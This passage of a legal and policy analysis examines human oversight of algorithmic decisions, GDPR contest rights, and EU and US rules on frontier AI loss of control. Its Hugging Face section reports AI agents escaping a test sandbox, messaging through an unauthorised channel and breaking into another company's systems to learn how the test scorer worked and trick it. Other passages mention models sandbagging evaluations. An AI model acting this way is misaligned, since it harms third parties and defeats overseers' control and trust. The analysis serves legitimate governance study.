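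Human oversight protects people only if the overseers are capable of it. Green (2021) surveyed 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms. Some restrict solely automated decisions, some require that officials be free to depart from an algorithm's advice, and others require human involvement to be "meaningful". Green found that all three approaches rely on abilities that the evidence suggests people lack. People struggle to judge how good an algorithm's advice is, and when they override it they often make the result worse.

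Green also concludes that these policies can do harm. An agency that wants to use a doubtful algorithm can promise that an official will check the results, which makes the algorithm easier to defend. The agency may then have less reason to ask whether the algorithm is good enough to use.

Companies can also benefit from promising human oversight. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) compare the phrase "human in the loop" to greenwashing, in which companies exaggerate how environmentally friendly they are. They point out that the law has sometimes rewarded use of the phrase. The EU's proposed AI Liability Directive, which the Commission has since withdrawn, excluded systems in which a human played a role. This gave companies an incentive to say a human was involved without explaining what that person did. Article 22 of the GDPR creates a similar incentive, though the SCHUFA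 ruling has weakened it.

Such policies have kept spreading despite Green's warning. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) describes human review as quickly becoming the default safeguard in US plans for AI in government, both in the White House's policy framework and in state bills.

### Automation bias and blame

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's output instead of looking for evidence that might contradict it. A loan officer who sees a low score may read the rest of the file as confirming it, or may not read the file at all. Huq wrote in 2020 that there was no strong evidence of this bias with machine learning, but such evidence now exists.

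The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists each read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system, some of which were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced did better when it was wrong, but their accuracy still fell from 82% to about 46%.

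Giving overseers an explanation of the output does not reliably solve the problem. In another experiment that the EDPS cites, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for patients described in short case histories. Their choices became less accurate when a wrong recommendation came with an easily understood explanation. Article 14 of the AI Act requires that overseers be able to interpret the system's output, but an explanation that makes a wrong output seem reasonable could make them less likely to question it.

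Automation bias stems partly from the overseer's job itself. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge noted in 1983 that organisations automate a task because the machine does it better than a person, then ask a person to check that the machine is doing it properly. She concluded that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task." An overseer of a system that is nearly always right also gets little practice at noticing its errors.

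Organisations can make oversight even harder. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three categories, which determined how much help they received. Advisers could formally override the category, but the EDPS reports that they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

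When human oversight fails, the overseer may get the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while the safety driver was watching a television show on a phone. US investigators found that the driver had been too distracted to act in time, and that Uber had done too little to make sure its drivers were paying attention. Prosecutors charged the driver but not Uber, and the driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

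The case shows how a company can design a job that people predictably do badly and leave the worker with most of the legal risk. It does not show that overseers take the blame for everything, since the driver was plainly at fault. Green expects a similar shift of blame in government, where an agency can point to the caseworker who approved a result and avoid questions about why it bought the algorithm.

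### Experiments on scores, loans and hiring

Several experiments have studied tasks closer to the bank's. In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) asked people recruited through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to predict how risky it would be to release defendants before trial, and paid them more for accurate predictions. Some participants also saw the predictions of a model trained on US Department of Justice data. Even they predicted less accurately than the model alone, and they could not judge their own accuracy or the model's. Seeing the model's predictions also led them to raise their risk estimates for black defendants and lower them for white ones.

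*The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (Green and Chen, 2019) reports a second experiment, which added a lending task and tested several ways of presenting the model's predictions. Some of these improved accuracy, but none led participants to rely more on the model when it performed well and less when it performed badly. These are early results from online workers with no training as judges or loan officers.

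People also seem to intervene in the wrong cases. *Putting a Human in the Loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2022) reports an online experiment in which 66% of participants preferred an algorithm's recommendations to equally accurate ones from a person when they had to delegate the decision entirely. The share rose by 7 percentage points when they could adjust the recommendations first. But their adjustments made the final decisions less accurate, and they were least likely to correct the recommendations that were furthest from the truth.

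The broadest evidence comes from *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), in which Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The shortfall was fairly small, at 0.23 standard deviations. The losses came in decision-making tasks, while tasks that involved creating something, such as writing text, tended to show gains.

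The pooled results also showed that combining people and AI improved on both when the people were better to begin with, but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. A bank whose software predicts repayment better than its loan officers can therefore expect to lose some accuracy by letting them override it. AI systems have improved a great deal since 2023, so cases where the AI is better are probably now the more common ones.

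Wilson and colleagues' finding supports the conclusion that a person's involvement can waste part of a better model's advantage. This is narrower than their own inference that better models may lead to poorer outcomes, because applicants are still better off than before if the model's improvement is larger than the loss from the person's interventions.

Average accuracy is also a demanding test for an overseer. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three levels of effective oversight. At the lowest, a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence. At the next, a person detects and corrects individual errors. At the highest, the person and the system together outperform either alone. The 2024 analysis shows that people often fail to reach the highest level in decision tasks. A bank might still reasonably employ an overseer who slightly lowers average accuracy but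 catches the rare disastrous error. The experiments with radiologists and with adjustable recommendations are stronger evidence against oversight, because there people failed to catch large errors.

Gaudeul and colleagues (2025), at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested 1,400 professionals on hiring and lending decisions. Some received recommendations from an AI system, either a version designed to reduce bias or one that was not. According to the EDPS, participants were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. Because the participants were professionals, the objection that online workers behave differently from trained staff does not apply. The results also suggest that failure to notice errors is only part of the problem, since some overseers may see that a recommendation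 is unfair and accept it because it suits their employer.

These experiments are more informative about overseers who check outputs one by one than about a staff member who reopens a loan refusal at the applicant's request. That reviewer knows that the applicant objects, and may have a document that was missing from the software's data, such as proof that a debt was repaid. The participants had no comparable information. They also did not have to decide whether to suspend a whole system, as Article 26 of the AI Act can require. An overseer who misses one wrong score might still notice that refusals have doubled in a month.

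### How often do people contest decisions?

Whether contest rights work depends heavily on how many people use them and how often a reviewer changes the decision. The GDPR does not require companies to publish either figure. Requiring this would not be hard, since the EU's Digital Services Act already makes online platforms report how many complaints they receive about their content moderation decisions and how many decisions they reverse. A similar duty for lenders would show how often refused applicants ask for human review and how often it changes the decision.

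Reversal rates would still be hard to interpret. Suppose 2% of refused applicants ask for a review and the bank reverses 30% of those refusals. The software may be wrong about nearly a third of everyone it refuses, or the few people who complain may have unusually strong cases. A reversal rate close to zero could mean that the software is excellent or that the reviewers approve its decisions without properly checking them. To find out which explanation is right, someone would have to re-examine a random sample of uncontested refusals.

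### Proposals for better oversight

Green proposes "institutional oversight", under which a government agency must first justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and show evidence that any human oversight it plans will work. The public then reviews the justification, and the agency can adopt the algorithm only after democratic approval.

A bank could meet the requirement for evidence by giving its loan officers a few hundred old applications, some with scores it knows are wrong, and counting how many of the wrong scores they catch. If they catch only one in ten, the bank should not present them as a safeguard. The requirement for democratic approval is harder to apply to a private bank, because voters have no say in what software it buys. A regulator could examine the evidence instead, but a trial before launch can't show how attentive the officers will be two years later.

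The EDPS concentrates on the conditions in which overseers work, and adopts four that Sterz and colleagues set out in 2024:

- the system gives the overseer a way to intervene and override its decisions;
- the overseer has the information needed to understand and evaluate them;
- the overseer has real authority to override a decision when appropriate;
- the overseer has "fitting intentions", meaning a genuine commitment to reducing the risks for everyone affected.

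The Polish advisers whose managers prohibited overrides did not meet the third condition. The fourth is the hardest to write into law, and the experiment with 1,400 professionals suggests that employers cannot take it for granted. It depends partly on incentives. For example, a bank that pays its officers by the number of files they close encourages them to agree with the software. The EDPS also asks employers for stable working conditions and enough time for each review, which would reduce the savings that led them to automate.

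The EDPS proposes to presume that a decision is automated when staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, even if a person formally makes the decision. The deployer would then have to supervise the system as if it were acting alone. This resembles the Court of Justice's approach in SCHUFA. The EDPS calls the four conditions necessary, but they may not be sufficient, because an officer with time, authority and good intentions can still believe a wrong score.

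Complaints can supply what such an officer lacks, because the people who make them know facts that the operator does not. Landau, Dempsey and colleagues (2024), in recommendations on how US government agencies should use automated systems, describe contestability as a valuable way to discover systemic errors. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine*, an article from the same project, adds that correcting such errors can save money in the long run. Gaube and colleagues give the example of a hospital compliance officer who uses patients' reports to require that an AI model be retrained.

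In 2020, Britain's exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise school grades. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted, and disadvantaged students were hit especially hard. An external advisory group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm. Students protested, and within days the government replaced the algorithm's results with teachers' assessments. Few systems harm so many people so visibly at once, though. A bank refuses loan applicants one at a time, and they have no way of finding each other to protest together.

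A faulty system can also keep running after individuals successfully challenge its decisions. Australia's "robodebt" scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax data and sent them debt notices when the two did not match. Employees were supposed to check the notices, but the EDPS reports that many did not do so properly, because targets rewarded the number of notices over their accuracy. From 2017, a tribunal set aside some of these debts because the calculation had no legal basis. The department did not appeal and kept using the same method on everyone else. The government did not concede that such a debt was invalid until November 2019, in a case that one recipient had brought in the Federal Court.

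Psyche argues for a right of appeal that would prevent this by putting the whole system under review. Its example is MiDAS, software with which the US state of Michigan wrongly accused tens of thousands of people of unemployment benefit fraud. A reviewer would ask whether an individual claimant was innocent and also whether the state had designed the software in a way that made errors likely.

The EU's laws could achieve part of this without a new kind of appeal. From December 2027, a run of successful challenges could trigger a bank's duty under Article 26 of the AI Act to suspend its loan software. But neither the GDPR nor Article 26 expressly requires the staff who review refusals to tell the staff who oversee the software what they find.

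## Why do rights over decisions not reach general-purpose and frontier AI?

Loan applicants, students and benefit claimants can contest a system's result because it is about them. A general-purpose model can do serious harm without producing a result about anyone in particular. In such cases the right to contest a result is of little use, however well a legislature drafts it.

A right to contest decisions helps only if there is an identifiable person, a decision about that person, someone responsible for the decision, a significant effect, and time to reverse the decision. The first four roughly match the legal requirements of Article 22 of the GDPR. The fifth is practical, since a review that comes too late to change anything does little good. A refused loan meets all five conditions, but four situations that arise with frontier models do not.

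| | Model before release | Model used only inside its developer | Help for a weapon-maker | Agent acting outside its instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifiable person? | No | Rarely | The user, but not the future victims | Sometimes |
| Decision about that person? | No | Rarely | Only if the company refuses or bans the user | Rarely |
| Responsible party? | The developer | The developer | The attacker, perhaps also the developer | Open to dispute |
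| Significant effect? | Not yet | Usually indirect | Possibly on thousands of people | Sometimes |
| Time to reverse it? | Yes | Sometimes | No | Rarely |

### Before release and inside the developer

A model's training data probably includes information about real people, who have rights under the GDPR over how the developer uses it. But until somebody uses the model to assess them, they have no decision to contest. The right to contest automated decisions does not cover the release of the model, even if releasing it is reckless, because executives make that decision and it concerns a product rather than a person.

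Developers also use some models only for their own work, such as writing software and running experiments. If a developer has such a model rank job applicants, those applicants have the same contest rights as with any other employer. But most of the work is not about people, and outsiders whom a mistake might harm usually don't know the model exists.

### Help for a weapon-maker

According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the European Commission expects developers of the most advanced models to address risks of large-scale harm, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents. If a model helps someone make a biological weapon, the people in danger are whoever is nearby when the attacker uses it. The model's answer is not about these people, and nobody can identify them when the model gives it.

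Only the weapon-maker might have a decision to contest. If the developer's software automatically closes that user's account, the closure is a decision about an identifiable person, although losing access to a chatbot may not be a significant enough effect for Article 22. A review would help a vaccine researcher whose account the software closed by mistake, but not the potential victims of a user whom the software failed to stop.

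### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. The models, working as agents, escaped the isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company whose platform hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a model it used only for internal research drove most of the activity. OpenAI called the incident evidence that agents can now take "dangerous actions that no human directed".

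The research groups METR and Redwood Research found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages through a channel OpenAI had not authorised, and that 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face (Forlini, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, 2026). They attacked it mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so that they could trick it.

Hugging Face was the main victim. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to some internal datasets and credentials, but no evidence of tampering with the models and datasets that the public uses. The company later found that the only customer content the agents had accessed was a set of test solutions in five datasets. OpenAI (2026) said that its models had also used four accounts on four other online services. The models used one account to relay traffic and another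 to store data, and only read the contents of the other two.

Hugging Face could not rely on Article 22 because it is a company, although South Africa's version of the right also covers companies. If one of those accounts belonged to a private individual, that person would have the best claim to a right to contest. The account holder is probably identifiable, which would meet the first condition.

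It is much harder to find a decision about the account holder. The agents used the account because it was useful to them, and would have used anyone else's in the same way. The score in SCHUFA, by contrast, was at least an assessment of the applicant. Recital 71 of the GDPR says that a decision "may include a measure", so a lawyer could argue that taking over the account was a decision. But that argument would make almost any automated act involving personal data a decision.

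The account holder also needs someone to send the request to. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing whose model was behind it, and OpenAI did not publicly accept responsibility until 21 July. The GDPR places its duties on the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. OpenAI ran the test, but it could argue that it never decided to process this person's data. A court might well reject that argument, since accepting it would let a company avoid its duties by losing control of its agents.

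Courts may rule on OpenAI's responsibility under other laws first. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that a legal nonprofit has sued the company under California's computer crime law, and that OpenAI calls the case completely without merit. The state of California has brought its own lawsuit.

The effect on the account holder was probably too small for Article 22, because changing a password is not comparable to losing a loan. Forlini raises the possibility of a similar attack on a bank or a hospital, which could easily have a significant effect. But if the attack forced a hospital to cancel an operation, the patient would still have no decision to contest, because the agents would have decided nothing about the patient.

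There was also no time for a review. The attack peaked between 11 and 13 July, and OpenAI did not know that its agents were responsible until about a week later. Hugging Face recorded more than 17,000 events in the attackers' log. Even if the account holder had requested a review immediately and a reviewer at OpenAI had agreed that the agents should never have used the account, the reviewer could not have undone what the agents had already read or copied.

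So people affected by the break-in had almost nothing to contest, but they had other protection. The GDPR requires companies to tell people about data breaches that put them at high risk, and lets people claim compensation for damage caused by violations of the regulation. These rules apply in much the same way whether the intruder is a person or an AI agent. Two days after OpenAI accepted responsibility, two members of the US Congress responded with a bill that would let the government order a dangerous model switched off, as Stan reported in *US bill would let DHS shut down 'rogue' AI models* (2026).

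### Could a model's developer count as the decision-maker?

The best counter-argument comes from SCHUFA, in which the Court of Justice treated a credit agency's score as the decision. By the same logic, a model's developer might make a decision when a deployer, such as a bank, draws strongly on the model's output. Contest rights would then apply to both the developer and the deployer.

For example, a bank might ask a general-purpose model whether to approve each loan application and almost always follow the answer. A refused applicant would have the same problem as the applicant in SCHUFA, because the company that knows most about the model is not the one that refused the loan.

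But SCHUFA held its own data about the applicant, chose which factors to count, and sold the result as an assessment of creditworthiness. In the example, the bank supplies the file, writes the instructions and decides how much weight to give the answer. The developer provides a tool that could just as well summarise or translate the file. The bank is therefore the natural decision-maker, and the applicant can already use Article 22 against it if no one there meaningfully reviews the answer.

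The counter-argument is strongest when a developer sells a finished credit-scoring service that runs on its own model, because it then does the same job as SCHUFA. It is also plausible when the developer and the bank design the screening together. According to Privacy Laws & Business, the Court held in Nacionalinis (C-683/21) that organisations are joint controllers if they both influence how and why personal data is processed, even if one has a limited role. A developer and a bank that decide together which data to use, how and why may therefore share the GDPR's duties.

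It is weak when the bank only pays for access to a model, and weaker still when the bank downloads an open-weight model, whose developer has published the files needed to run it. In that case, the developer never receives the applicant's data and may not know that the bank is using its model.

Making the developer responsible would not guarantee the applicant an explanation either. The developer knows how it trained the model, but may not know why the model recommended refusing this loan. Privacy Laws & Business reports that, in Ligue des droits humains (C-817/19), the Court ruled out self-learning systems for screening air passengers under an EU law on terrorism and serious crime. The Court reasoned that such systems can be too opaque for anyone to understand why they flagged a passenger. That ruling does not apply to bank loans, but an applicant who demanded reasons from a developer would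 face the same difficulty.

Even if a court accepted the whole counter-argument, it would still have to find a deployer that relied on an output about a particular person. The Hugging Face incident involved no such deployer or output. The developer's liability would also concern the model's use for loans, and the developer could continue to offer the model to everyone else.

Data protection regulators have broader powers. In March 2023 Italy's regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy, and ChatGPT was unavailable there for about four weeks. The order was about OpenAI's handling of personal data in general and did not depend on anyone contesting a decision.

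### Where contest rights do apply

Contest rights do protect people when a company uses a general-purpose model to make decisions about them. Nannini and colleagues note that a recruitment agent, which the AI Act treats as high-risk, can also trigger Article 22 of the GDPR. The obligations for a customer service agent are usually lighter, but the agent becomes high-risk if a company builds it into credit or insurance decisions.

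Rights over decisions depend on how the deployer uses the software, not on how powerful it is. A rejected candidate has the same rights whether the employer used a simple formula or a frontier model. This is an advantage over laws that identify models by a threshold of training compute, which legislators must revise as the technology changes.

Agents could make contest rights more important, because an agent can handle a case from start to finish without an employee. An agent that answers a customer's complaint might also refuse a refund, cancel a contract or reject a request for more time to pay. Many of these decisions are too minor for Article 22, but some are not, and Quebec's law has no significance threshold.

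A large number of decisions could also make human reviews harder to provide. If an employer's AI agent rejects 50,000 candidates a year and 2% of them ask for a human review, staff must reopen 1,000 cases. The employer might then have another agent prepare the reviews, and the staff who sign them could come to rely on its conclusions.

Another problem is that many deployers may use the same model. If that model underrates people who have taken a career break, twenty employers could reject the same candidate, who would have to contest each decision separately. A successful challenge might change one employer's decision, but Article 22 does not require that employer to tell the model's developer, or the developer to correct the model.

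### Operator duties can miss frontier models too

Operator duties do not need an identifiable person to complain, but many depend on how a company uses AI, which may limit how well they suit frontier models. Articles 14, 20 and 26 of the EU's AI Act apply only to high-risk systems, mostly those for uses that the law lists. South Korea's rules for high-impact AI take a similar approach.

Nannini and colleagues explain that when a company builds an agent on another company's general-purpose model, the law regulates the model and the resulting system separately. If a bank builds a loan agent on a frontier model, the bank's duties under the high-risk rules will cover only the agent. Those duties do not require the model's developer to be able to stop the model everywhere else, or before anyone has built a product on it.

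Testing a model's hacking ability is not a listed use. Even if the high-risk rules had applied in July 2026, they would probably not have required OpenAI to assign an overseer to its test or to stop the test when the agents misbehaved.

A list of high-risk uses makes sense for software that does one job, because legislators can predict from the job who might get hurt. It works less well for a frontier model, which may have dangerous abilities before anyone has chosen a use for it. Someone might also get help making a weapon from a chat service that other people use for homework, and legislatures are unlikely to list homework help as high-risk.

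Legislators can instead attach duties to the model itself, as the EU does for general-purpose models and South Korea does for systems above its compute threshold. This can also leave gaps. Nannini and colleagues point out that a frontier model could in principle be too narrow to count as general-purpose under EU law. One example might be a very capable model that only designed proteins, which could be especially useful to someone making weapons.

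The AI Act's reach also depends on when an incident happens, because the Act has an exemption for research, testing and development. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the EU is investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident and Anthropic over a model that gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both incidents happened during testing. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" at that stage. Bot Mutiny quotes an unnamed Commission official who agreed that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but said that it becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market.

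The Commission's reading would cover the Hugging Face incident, because it affected customers in the EU. But it would make the duties enforceable only after a developer had failed to contain its model, even though the rules are meant to prevent such failures. In practice, the AI Office has already begun to ask about precautions. Its requests for information cover whether developers run models in environments that the models cannot break out of, as Constantin reported in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026).

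The Commission also has to find out that a model has escaped. Bot Mutiny says members of the Scientific Panel, independent experts who advise the Commission, are concerned that many such incidents may go unreported.

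## What does EU law require about loss of control?

No binding rule in the AI Act expressly requires a developer to halt a model that people can no longer control. A voluntary code comes closest. Since August 2026, the European Commission has also been able to demand that a developer take a model off the EU market. Both the code and this power are in the part of the EU's system that regulates the most capable general-purpose models directly, regardless of their use, and so avoids the main gap in the high-risk rules.

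### Which models count

The Act calls these "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model falls into this class if it has high-impact capabilities. The law presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, a tenth of South Korea's threshold. The Commission can change this threshold. It can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel, using Commission criteria such as the number of users and the model's access to tools.

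A developer whose model crosses the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks. The developer can contest the classification by showing that the model isn't capable enough to pose a systemic risk (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025).

More developers may soon want to do so. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine frontier AI laws, bills and voluntary frameworks by the Washington think tank CSIS, counts about eighteen models above 10²⁵ operations as of May 2026, only three of them above 10²⁶. In a statement published with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's voluntary code, the experts who led the drafting said they had assumed these rules would apply to 5 to 15 developers. They warned that the threshold could cover hundreds of models within a few years.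 The AI Office would then have to divide its attention among many models far from the frontier.

### Four binding duties

Under the European Union's *Article 55*, the developer of a model with systemic risk must:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level;
- keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay;
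- give the model and its physical infrastructure adequate cybersecurity protection.

Articles 53 and 54 add lighter duties for general-purpose models of any size. For example, developers must keep technical documentation and have a copyright policy, and those outside the EU must appoint a representative there.

None of these articles mentions loss of control or requires a developer to be able to switch its model off. Article 14 requires a stop button, but only for high-risk systems.

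The duty to mitigate covers risks from a model's development as well as from its release and use. This is hard to reconcile with what a lawyer told Euronews after the Hugging Face break-in, that the Act doesn't apply during testing. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a developer uses only for research before release. But according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a model also counts as on the market once its developer builds it into an AI system and puts that system into service. An exemption for purely internal processes doesn't cover models with systemic risk. A developer that runs a frontier model only for its own staff may therefore already be subject to the Article 55 duties, at least if it does so in the EU. The argument is weaker in the United States, where most frontier developers do much of their internal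 work.

### Where loss of control appears

The Act comes closest to addressing loss of control in its recitals, which explain the law but are not binding. The European Commission's *Recital 110* page lists risks that "international approaches" have identified, including "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" and models that copy themselves or train other models. This recital helps to show which risks a developer must assess under Article 55.

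The Code of Practice for general-purpose models, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, covers loss of control in its Safety and Security chapter. The chapter defines it as the risk that people will no longer be able to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", and lists deception, self-replication and resistance to changes in a model's goals as possible causes.

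Because the definition concerns an ability, a developer has to consider the risk before anything goes wrong. On a natural reading, losing any one of the three abilities is enough. For example, OpenAI could presumably have shut down the agents that attacked Hugging Face once it knew what they were doing, but it was clearly not directing them.

### What the Code commits a signatory to do

CSET notes that loss of control is one of four risks that signatories must always assess. The others are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

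Suppose a developer plans to release an agent that writes and runs software. The developer first defines risk tiers, which are levels of danger described mainly by what a model can do. The Code lets the developer choose the tiers, but they must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. One tier might be that a model can copy itself to an outside server without help, and a higher one that it can do so without being detected by the developer's monitoring systems. For each risk, the developer also estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far.

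The developer then tests the model, works through scenarios in which people lose control of it, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. Lighter tests continue throughout development. CSIS explains that outside evaluators must take part unless the model is similar to one already considered safe enough or the developer cannot find qualified experts. The Code acknowledges that tests for loss of control have a particular weakness, because a model may detect an evaluation and deliberately do badly. Developers must therefore add a safety margin for what their tests might have missed.

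The Code suggests safety mitigations such as monitoring the model's inputs and outputs, training it to refuse some requests, and giving access to a few vetted users first. It also mentions defences against a model undermining other safeguards, and its security rules count AI models among possible insider threats. But its examples of safety mitigations do not include a means of shutting the model down, even though its definition of loss of control depends partly on whether people can do that.

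The most important commitment is that signatories will proceed with a model's development, release or use only if they find the risks acceptable. If the risks are unacceptable, or look likely to become so soon, the signatory must withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall the model "as necessary", add mitigations and assess it again before proceeding. Because this applies to development too, a signatory might have to pause a training run.

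By the time it releases the model, the developer must give the AI Office a report that justifies its decision and describes the conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. It must normally update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months.

This is a serious procedure, but the developer sets the tiers, runs most of the tests and decides what level of risk is acceptable. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter to EU leaders in which three civil society groups object that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. The groups want the EU to build the capacity to check such claims itself.

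### Reporting an incident

A signatory has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or a model copying its own weights (the numbers that make it work) out of secure storage. The limit is two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm.

The five-day deadline starts only when the developer becomes aware of its model's involvement. Yicai's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026) reports that after the Hugging Face break-in, Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post. That could happen without anyone missing the deadline, because OpenAI publicly accepted responsibility soon after finding out that its agents were involved.

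The deadlines also depend on harm or a breach. If a model resisted shutdown in a laboratory but caused no damage and did not copy anything out of it, the developer would probably record this as a "near miss". The developer might then have to revise its risk assessment, but none of the deadlines would clearly apply.

### Who signed

In July 2025, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral AI and Anthropic committed to signing the Code, and Meta refused, according to *General-Purpose AI Code Of Practice (Working Groups 2, 3)*. xAI signed only the safety chapter, according to GPAI Safeguards, so it has the same commitments on loss of control as the full signatories.

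Article 55 still binds Meta, even though it refused to sign the Code. A developer that doesn't sign must show the Commission that it meets the duties in some other adequate way. The Code is not law even for those who sign it. If a signatory releases a model that it has itself judged too dangerous, the legal question is still whether it violated Article 55, although it would have great difficulty explaining how it had mitigated the risk.

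### Is there a legal duty to halt a model?

| | AI Act, Article 55 | Code of Practice, safety chapter | AI Act, Article 93 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts? | The developer | The developer, if it signed | The Commission |
| Is it binding? | Yes | No | Yes, with fines for refusal |
| Does it mention loss of control? | No | Yes, with a definition | No |
| Does it provide for stopping a model? | Not expressly | Yes, if the developer finds the risks unacceptable | Yes, by restriction, withdrawal or recall |

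A lawyer could argue that Article 55 implies a duty to stop running a model if no filter, retraining or limit on access would make it controllable, because stopping is then the only mitigation left. The argument is reasonable, but Article 55 does not define how much risk is too much, and no court appears to have ruled on the point.

From December 2027, a bank will have to suspend its loan software if it has reason to think that the software presents a risk. Oddly, a developer with reason to think that it is losing control of its frontier model only has to "assess and mitigate" the risk.

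### The Commission's power to remove a model

According to the European Commission's *Article 93* page, the Commission "may request" that a developer restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it, where this is "necessary and appropriate". The Commission can fine a developer that refuses. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) gives the maximum fine as 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

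The Commission can also request mitigation measures if its own evaluation of the model has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. Article 93 does not set that condition for withdrawal or recall, though a developer would surely argue that removing a model without evaluating it first was not "necessary". The AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the developer before the Commission requests any measure. If the developer offers to reduce the risk, for example by keeping agents off the internet during tests, the Commission can make that promise binding and close the case.

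A recital in the Act (European Union (2024)) gives developers the same procedural rights as manufacturers under product safety law, including the usual ten working days to respond in non-urgent cases. That is a long time if a model is already acting outside its developer's control, given that OpenAI's agents did most of their damage in three days.

The power is also limited to the EU market. A withdrawal would cut off European customers, but the developer could keep running the model elsewhere. A withdrawal would also have done little about the Hugging Face attack, which came mainly from a model that OpenAI had not released. If a developer has published a model's weights, a recall cannot retrieve copies people have already downloaded.

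The Commission gained these powers on 2 August 2026 and has so far used the mildest, the Article 91 power to demand information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with extra questions about Article 55 for developers of models with systemic risk. TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026) reports more than thirty recipients.

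On 11 September a Commission spokesperson said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases", according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026). Bot Mutiny reports that by October the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests about their agents' attacks, after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient. In November the AI Office asked both companies for more information, including how many incidents there had been and whether new models are becoming harder to monitor, Uuk notes. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in early December the Commission was assessing the replies and could open formal investigations before the end of the month. The Commission has not publicly asked any developer to withdraw or recall a model.

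### Did EU legislators consider mandatory shutdown?

CSIS reports that the legislators who negotiated the AI Act "never entertained" mandatory shutdown authority, not even those in the European Parliament who wanted the strictest rules. Member state governments were reluctant to impose any duties on frontier developers. CSIS contrasts this with the "kill switch" in a California bill that the state's governor vetoed in 2024.

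The finding is hard to reconcile with Article 93 if taken literally, since the same legislators let the Commission have a model recalled. The two are compatible if "shutdown" means switching off a model and its copies wherever they run. Withdrawal and recall are ordinary tools of product safety law, which authorities use to get faulty products out of shops. Legislators seem to have extended those tools to AI models without designing any for a model that escapes its developer's control. Negotiators settled much of the Act in closed meetings, so outsiders cannot easily check CSIS's account, but the four duties in Article 55 are consistent with it.

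The EU is still an exception because of how it supervises models, but it has no general requirement that developers be able to shut a frontier model down. CSIS finds that EU rules cover more models, more risks and more kinds of harm than any US state law, and the Commission can act against a model before anyone has proved damage in court. Loss of control is mentioned in a recital that repeats international concerns and in a code that outside experts wrote after the Act had passed. Articles 51 to 55 do not mention it, so a country that copied them without the recitals and the Code would have no rule that does.

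## Do US state frontier AI laws require anyone to halt a model?

No US state law requires a developer to halt a frontier model, even one that has escaped its developer's control. California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on the most capable models. These laws mainly require developers to describe their precautions, take the precautions they describe, and report serious incidents. A stricter California bill, Senate Bill 1047, would have required developers to be able to switch their models off. The legislature passed it in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

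### The full shutdown in SB 1047

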